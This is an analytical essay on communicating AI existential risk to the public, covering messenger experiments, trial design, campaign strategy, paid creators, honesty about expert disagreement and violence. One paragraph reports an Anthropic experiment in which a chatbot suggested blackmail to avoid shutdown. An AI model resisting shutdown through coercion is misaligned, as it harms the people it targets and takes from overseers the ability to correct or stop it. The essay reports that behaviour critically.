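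These trials give the best estimate of a warning's effect when it comes from no particular messenger, and that effect is real but small. Field found an even smaller effect when he gave a short text to people trained in machine learning, who may have had firmer views to begin with.

### One speaker in front of an audience

The Harvard event of March 2026 tested a much stronger intervention. Nate Soares, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

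Newcomers moved furthest:

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | −4 |

People who know the arguments may have already taken them into account. But the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, so people whose minds had just changed may have decided in hindsight that they had known little. The drop among experts comes from two people.

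Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and it had no control group. The audience had just heard a speaker predict extinction and may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The 40 people who answered only the first set of questions may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. Only Soares gave the talk, so the result can't show whether he or his arguments persuaded people.

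Bayes' theorem allows a rough comparison of these studies. A person who moved from 13.5% to 20.3%, the averages in the Observatory's first study, would be giving the warning a likelihood ratio of 1.6. For the Harvard averages the ratio is 1.3, the same as Dana gave the consultant who sells safety audits. The averages don't show that many people did not move and a few moved a lot, and both studies probably overstate persuasion. The typical listener seems to have given these warnings no more weight than Dana would give to someone with a product to sell.

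### Studies that change the source

Two Chinese studies come closer to isolating the messenger's effect. In one, 102 students took part in a simulation of ordinary social media browsing, and researchers varied the expert credibility of an online opinion leader and how emotional the message was. With so few students, only very large differences would be distinguishable from chance.

The other study tested a wider range of sources. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes an online experiment in April 2026 with 635 Chinese adults. Participants received information about either visible or invisible risks of AI from one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. They reported their trust in AI and in science before and after receiving the information, as well as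 how credible they found it and how much they feared AI.

Zhang's experiment assigned the source at random, which the other experiments did not. But its sources are types, such as "scientists", rather than individuals, so the audience has no record, salary or politics to judge. The data record also lists no measure of belief in extinction. Trust in the Chinese government and Chinese companies may work differently from trust in their American counterparts, so the six sources could easily rank in a different order in an American version.

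### How to test the messenger alone

A decisive trial would show the same text to everyone who reads a warning and assign the speaker's name at random. Hovland and Weiss did this in 1951 by putting false names on articles. A researcher today could do it without false names, because several warnings about AI have many signatories. Hinton and Altman both signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, so a survey could tell some people that Hinton signed it and others that Altman did. The pause letter would allow the same comparison between Musk and Yoshua Bengio, and the superintelligence statement between Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

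The trial needs two comparison groups, one that sees no statement and one that sees it without a name. Suppose the researchers ask a month later whether people are concerned that AI will end humanity, and get these invented results:

| What people saw | Concerned a month later |
|---|---|
| No statement | 45% |
| Statement without a name | 48% |
| Statement with Hinton's name | 53% |
| Statement with Altman's name | 46% |

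The warning alone raises concern by 3 percentage points. Adding Hinton's name raises it by another 5, while adding Altman's lowers it by 2. The unnamed version shows that Hinton's name accounts for only 5 of the 8 points in his group. Altman's version still raises concern by 1 point over the 45% in the group that saw no warning, but without that group for comparison, it would appear to reduce concern.

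Differences this small require large groups. When about half of people give a certain answer, the smallest difference between two groups that a trial can reliably detect is roughly:

2 / √(number of people in each group)

"Reliably" here means four times out of five, at the usual standard of statistical significance. The same rule gives an idea of what the existing studies could have detected if they had asked a yes-or-no question:

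| Study | People in each group | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, one news item against another | 50 | 28 points |
| Zhang, one source against another | about 106 | 19 points |
| Oxford dissertation | about 300 | 12 points |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third trial | about 1,200 | 6 points |

The trial would need 1,600 people in each of its four groups, or 6,400 in all, to detect Hinton's 5-point effect. If a quarter of participants dropped out before the follow-up, the researchers would need to recruit about 8,500. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three trials together, so the main obstacle is probably not cost. Testing whether a name has a larger effect on one party than on the other takes about four times as many people, because it means comparing two differences, each measured in half of the sample.

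How long an effect lasts matters as much as its size. A trial that stopped on the first day could find a large effect that fades within weeks, as the effect in the Yale experiment did. Researchers should ask again after one month and after six, and present the later questions as a separate survey so that people don't try to match their earlier answers.

The questions should also cover more than belief. Before any mention of AI, people could list the threats to humanity that come to mind, to measure salience. They could then estimate the risk from AI, say how worried they are and rank AI among other political issues. Finally, the researchers could offer to send a message to each person's representative and count how many people accept. If Hinton's name raised the risk estimates but none of the other measures, campaigners would learn that something other than doubt about the risk had kept people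 from acting.

Researchers should use a questionnaire to measure people's trust in each speaker some weeks before showing them the speaker's statement. If people rate Hinton just after reading his warning, those who agree with it will tend to call him trustworthy, and it will look as if trust caused their agreement, even though the agreement came first.

Even a trial like this would leave out much of how warnings spread. People in a survey read whatever is in front of them, while Dana's brother would change the channel when the senator came on. Researchers could let another group choose which signatory to hear from, and see how many people hear a warning from someone they dislike. They could also ask each participant to bring to the follow-up a friend who had not seen the statement. If the friends of people who saw Hinton's name had become more worried than the friends of people who saw no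 name, the name would have affected more than the people who read it.

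## What does this imply for telling the public about AI risk?

No decisive trial has shown which speakers and topics work best for warning the public about AI existential risk. For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Many campaigners now address the public directly, but they disagree about whether experts, political allies, online creators or neighbours should deliver the message, and about how much to say about extinction.

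### Experts or a popular movement?

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that campaigners should not build a popular movement. He thinks their cause already has credible experts and broad public support for regulation, and that a movement could damage both.

His main example is a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to reject in 2025. He says opposition from the populist right helped to persuade them because it looked spontaneous. A senator who gets 5,000 calls cares less about those callers' votes than about how many other voters agree with them. If a campaign group recruited the callers, the senator learns much less about everyone else, and the same is true of signatures on an open letter when one organiser gathered them all.

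Leicht also doubts that a movement could keep asking for the right things. Useful AI policies change as the technology does, but people who join for a specific demand may see any change to it as betrayal. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be defending an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can justify switching from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction falling. More popular causes, such as general hostility to big companies, could then take over the movement. He prefers narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

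Alex McCoy, a progressive organiser, takes the opposite view. He told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that AI safety supporters will never outweigh the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with groups that have power of their own. Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of political funds, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy would organise people around issues that already worry them, such as jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He says a message about extinction doesn't bring hundreds of people to a protest. A march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

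McCoy led the left wing of Humans First, a campaign group whose short history supports parts of both arguments. The Center for AI Safety incubated the group and lent it money. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes a meeting in a church hall in March 2026, where dozens of New Yorkers from left and right gathered under the group's name. A month later the group rebranded as conservative under Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. McCoy has since left the group.

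Opponents of Humans First called it a front for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. Leicht had predicted this kind of attack. But Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* found the criticism mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington. In July more than 30 people joined a Humans First protest against a data centre in New Jersey. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, and their anger was genuine regardless of who funded the national organisation. Those the reporter spoke to knew little about the group beyond its name.

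The protest also supports Leicht's fear that other causes will take over. One local organiser said her focus was on opposing the data centre, but a data centre kept out of one town may just be built in another. A coalition reduces existential risk only if the policies its members want also make it harder to build dangerous AI. Requiring companies to test their models and admit outside auditors could protect children from harmful chatbots and also reveal that a model evades human control, whereas a minimum age for chatbot users would only protect children.

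### What the Seismic message test measured

A survey by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, gives some support to McCoy's choice of topics. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. On average, a respondent saw each message about three times, alongside different messages.

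Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

This kind of test ranks messages against one another, so a low rank doesn't mean that a message failed. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four still has to pick a strongest and a weakest, and so does someone who would sign nothing. Respondents also reported only what they found compelling. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that ranked highest may therefore produce fewer calls to legislators than its rank suggests.

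The test varied the theme and style of the messages but not the speaker, so it can't show how a warning about extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, or from a respondent's own pastor, would have ranked. Leaving out the speaker may have hurt the existential risk theme more than the others, because a mother can judge whether a chatbot might harm her child but has to take somebody's word about extinction. Researchers could test this by randomly attributing messages on all six themes to the same few speakers. If existential risk ranked higher when respondents trusted the speaker, the lack of a trusted speaker would partly explain its last place.

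Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. They ran the test before the break-ins of summer 2026, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

They still want campaigners to keep extinction in mind. They hope public anger over present harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots, will lead to testing, audits and legal liability that also reduce catastrophic risks. They call this a spillover and compare it to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They also accept that politicians could stop at age restrictions and symbolic bans. Nobody has yet shown that the spillover happens with AI.

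### Saying it plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that campaigners fail because they are too timid. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner, so someone who sounds ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone invites others to treat the belief as shameful. He recommends naming the danger in plain words and pointing out that Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers share the concern. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest worry his companions would voice was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more afraid of superintelligence wiping out humanity.

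Soares applies this to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. As he describes it, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He argues that such a mild remedy looked suspicious coming from people who said they feared extinction, and that politicians treated the bill as ordinary business regulation. A friend of his who helped draft it concluded instead that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

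Nate Soares has better evidence from people he asked to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and most of the people working in AI he asked declined to comment, and few of the celebrities he wrote to replied. All of this comes from his own account. His results suggest that some influential people respond well to a blunt, book-length argument. Seismic's respondents read short messages, so both findings can be right.

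There is a little evidence on citing experts. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four short texts on AI risk. After reading that experts are worried, 80% said they were more concerned, compared with 84% after a story about people gradually losing control of AI. With 25 people per text, a difference this small could easily be chance. Readers of the expert text finished the survey in 97 seconds on average, while readers of the story took more than four minutes. Wilson also had no comparison group, relied on people's own judgments of how much the text had changed their minds, and recruited a fifth of the sample from friends and family.

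Speakers can be plain about AI risk without treating their conclusion as obvious. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that people feel patronised when they disagree with a claim that a speaker calls obvious. The commenter advised speakers to say which steps of the argument are contentious, so that listeners feel free to object. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe, and said he wasn't asking anyone to feign certainty.

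### Speakers whom conservatives trust

Most people who campaign on AI safety lean left, so conservatives often hear the warning from people they disagree with on other subjects. In September 2025 a psychology professor gave a talk on superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He began with extinction, but because he had found many people strangely unworried by it, he spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion if humanity survived.

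He reported good questions afterwards and follow-up interviews in conservative media. This suggests that people paid attention, but nobody measured whether the audience's opinions changed. The approach is consistent with the experiment on the HPV vaccine, in which people were more open to an unwelcome argument from someone who seemed to share their values. Weapons of mass destruction may be another suitable topic, because Seismic's messages about them appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

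This kind of trust depends on the speaker being what he seems. The professor told the conference that most AI developers were liberal atheists who looked down on religion. When someone later asked online whether he opposed atheism, he answered that he had considered himself an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic. He had not lied, and he does identify as a conservative, but religious listeners could have come away thinking he shared more of their beliefs than he does. Some might trust him less if they found out.

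Speakers who win over one side can put off the other. Some progressives considering joining the New Jersey protest wrote to its local organiser, worried about what else Humans First stood for. Spitfire News criticised the group's links with the right, including an organiser's praise for an AI policy proposal by Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. It said Blackburn had strongly hinted that her child safety bill was meant to keep transgender content from children. Kremer defended splitting the left and right groups, saying people in a movement have to trust whoever leads it.

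An alternative is to let each group keep its own spokespeople. In March 2026 faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations issued a joint declaration, announced for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement of shared principles on AI* (Hardin, 2026). A union official can explain it to members in terms of jobs, and a pastor can explain it in terms of human dignity. But the shared message is vague. People can support one of its headings, "Keeping Humans In Charge", without believing that AI might cause extinction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also notes that little connects striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence.

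### Neighbours and online creators

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to explain the danger in their own communities. He worked in television and video production and knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly urges campaigners to visit town halls, unions and churches and speak to people there as equals. Both proposals rely on opinion leaders like the teacher on Dana's street.

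Online creators fall somewhere between a celebrity and a neighbour, because their followers don't know them personally but may have watched them for years. The Frame Fellowship trains creators to cover AI, and during its first eight-week programme, fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya and has spent most of her adult life in London. She makes videos mainly about AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70% women and that San Francisco researchers would struggle to reach.

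The fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, which promotes the programme. That is about 27,000 views per piece. A second group started in September 2026, and *Meet the Fellows* gives the aim as developing "credible communicators". The programme has reported how much content its fellows produced and how many views it received, but not whether viewers trusted the fellows or changed their minds.

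Paying to reach an established audience is much faster than building one. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow got 1.8 million.

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out which video makers give donors the most for their money. In Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), named after an organisation that evaluates charities, they calculated:

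quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience weight × clarity weight × message weight

The audience weight is higher for viewers with more influence, the clarity weight measures how well a video conveys an important point, and the message weight measures how closely the video matches what the donor wants viewers to hear. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good channels produced 150–300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while a dollar of YouTube advertising buys about 8 ordinary minutes.

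These figures make video makers look about 20 to 40 times better than advertising, but part of the gap comes from the weights. Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, got an audience weight of 12, partly because three people said he was the reason they worked in the field. With that weight and no other adjustment, 12.5 ordinary minutes count as 150. The results also depend heavily on uncertain data. Michaël Trazzi, who makes short videos, said that correcting his viewing figures and costs would raise his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch kept his higher cost estimate because it included Trazzi's unpaid time.

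The formula measures minutes watched, not whether viewers changed their beliefs. Three people changing careers is better evidence of influence than millions of views, but those cases came up in informal conversations, and nobody knows how many viewers did nothing.

### One celebrity or ten thousand local speakers?

Reach is only the first of several numbers that determine how many people a warning affects:

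people moved = reach × share attending × share moved × share still moved later

"Attending" here means paying attention to the warning, and "moved" means becoming more worried because of it. The figures in this comparison are invented:

| | One celebrity post | 10,000 local speakers with 100 listeners each |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share attending | 10% | 80% |
| Share of those moved | 0.5% | 3% |
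| Share still moved later | 25% | 50% |
| People moved | 2,500 | 12,000 |

The celebrity reaches 20 times as many people, but the local speakers have nearly five times the lasting effect. If the celebrity moved 3% of those attending, as the local speakers do, instead of 0.5%, the post would have a lasting effect on 15,000 people, more than the local speakers achieve. The two methods would have the same effect at 2.4%. No study has measured this difference in rates for a warning about AI, so nobody can say in general which method is better.

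The totals also don't show how much work each method takes. An average local speaker has a lasting effect on 1.2 people, so matching the celebrity's 2,500 would take about 2,100 speakers. A campaigner who can persuade one film star to post, but can recruit only 500 speakers, should choose the film star. One who already has the support of a union or a network of churches might find it easier to recruit the speakers.

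The calculation should also include backlash. If the celebrity's post made 0.5% of those who paid attention to it more worried and 0.6% less worried, it would reduce concern overall, however many people saw it. In that case, a campaigner would do better to choose a less famous speaker whom few people dislike.

The formula treats listeners as separate individuals, which probably underestimates the benefit of using both methods. People may need to hear a worry from several contacts before they share it, and a celebrity's post gives the local speakers a reason to bring it up. But some people could hear both, so adding 2,500 to 12,000 could count them twice.

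### Borrowed trust and hidden payments

Hank Green, the best-known presenter of SciShow, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes other views seriously. ControlAI paid to reach viewers whose trust Green had earned by explaining science, even though he doesn't fully share its fears. This is fair if viewers know who paid and that Green is not vouching for the conclusion. His later, unsponsored interviews with people on several sides of the question help because viewers can hear his doubts in them.

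Suppose Dana watches a creator's video warning about AI and thinks the creator is as disinterested as the retired researcher, whose warning raised her estimate from 5% to 17%. If she learns that a campaign group paid for the video, she might give it no more weight than the warning from the consultant who sells safety audits, which raised her estimate only to 7%. In that case, hiding the payment would leave her estimate ten points higher than disclosing it would.

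Payment doesn't make a speaker dishonest, and creators who spend weeks on a subject need an income. The Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. On the page for its *Digital Media Accelerator*, the institute openly asks for applicants who already have a following. But few viewers will see that page, so the creators should name the funder in the video itself.

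Humans First has been less open. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the Center for AI Safety's loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders. Transformer disclosed in the same article that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given the Center more than $10 million, which readers can consider when judging the reporting. The political funds that Meta, OpenAI and their allies support should meet the same standard of disclosure when they attack "doomers".

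Local speakers are the least likely to have a financial interest, but campaigners could waste that advantage by giving them a script. Ten thousand people reading the same text provide almost no more evidence than one, because reading it aloud doesn't show that they have assessed the argument themselves. Neighbours would learn more from speakers who were free to look into the argument and say which parts they doubt.

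### Being honest about disagreement

Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that the Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks only cranks worry about AI. But the listener could reply that Yann LeCun is just as eminent and sees almost no risk, which would make the speaker look uninformed or misleading. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

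An accurate summary can still be alarming. A speaker could say that some of the most accomplished AI scientists think AI might kill everyone, that others think this extremely unlikely, and that about half of the researchers in a large survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Giving both sides equal time can be dishonest, as British coverage of the MMR vaccine showed. It is better to say roughly how many experts hold each view and to mention that most of the researchers invited to take the survey did not respond.

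At the National Conservatism conference, the professor said that people who know more about AI generally give a higher probability of doom. A reader later pointed out that thousands of engineers know a lot about AI and keep building it. The professor replied that he should have said people who know more about AI *risk*. The revised claim is easier to defend but less persuasive, since many people study AI risk because they were already worried about it.

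Competition for viewers creates a similar temptation. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it got 10 million views. He took the word from a detail in Anthropic's own paper, but someone who saw only the title could have thought it described a real crime.

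### Alarm and violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into, and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' home addresses in his bag. A blog in his name had discussed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed the attack on inflammatory language from "doomers".

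Someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone may conclude that attacking them is justified. That conclusion is wrong even if the belief is true, because several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and hurting one executive would not stop them. An attack would also give governments a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as dangerous. Speakers who predict extinction should explain this openly, because a frightened listener may not work it out alone.

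Transformer argues that silence would be more dangerous, because political organising gives angry people something lawful to do. It points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate change is gradual and has millions of contributors, whereas some AI campaigners expect disaster within years and blame a handful of companies. If the suspect did carry out the attack, he did so despite having access to a lawful group. But posting in a forum is a weak form of participation, and nobody can count the people whom organised campaigning has calmed.

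Avoiding the subject of extinction would not remove the danger of violence either. People in AI safety condemned the attack, but many others online celebrated it, apparently because they were angry at rich executives rather than afraid of superintelligence. A campaign about jobs and unaccountable billionaires could therefore encourage violence as easily as one about human survival.

Sherman lost a job over this kind of language. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut the companies down.

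A speaker can't find out whether such words are safe by testing them on ordinary audiences. If one listener in 50 million responded with violence, a warning that reached 100 million people would lead to two attacks on average, and a survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly include neither attacker.
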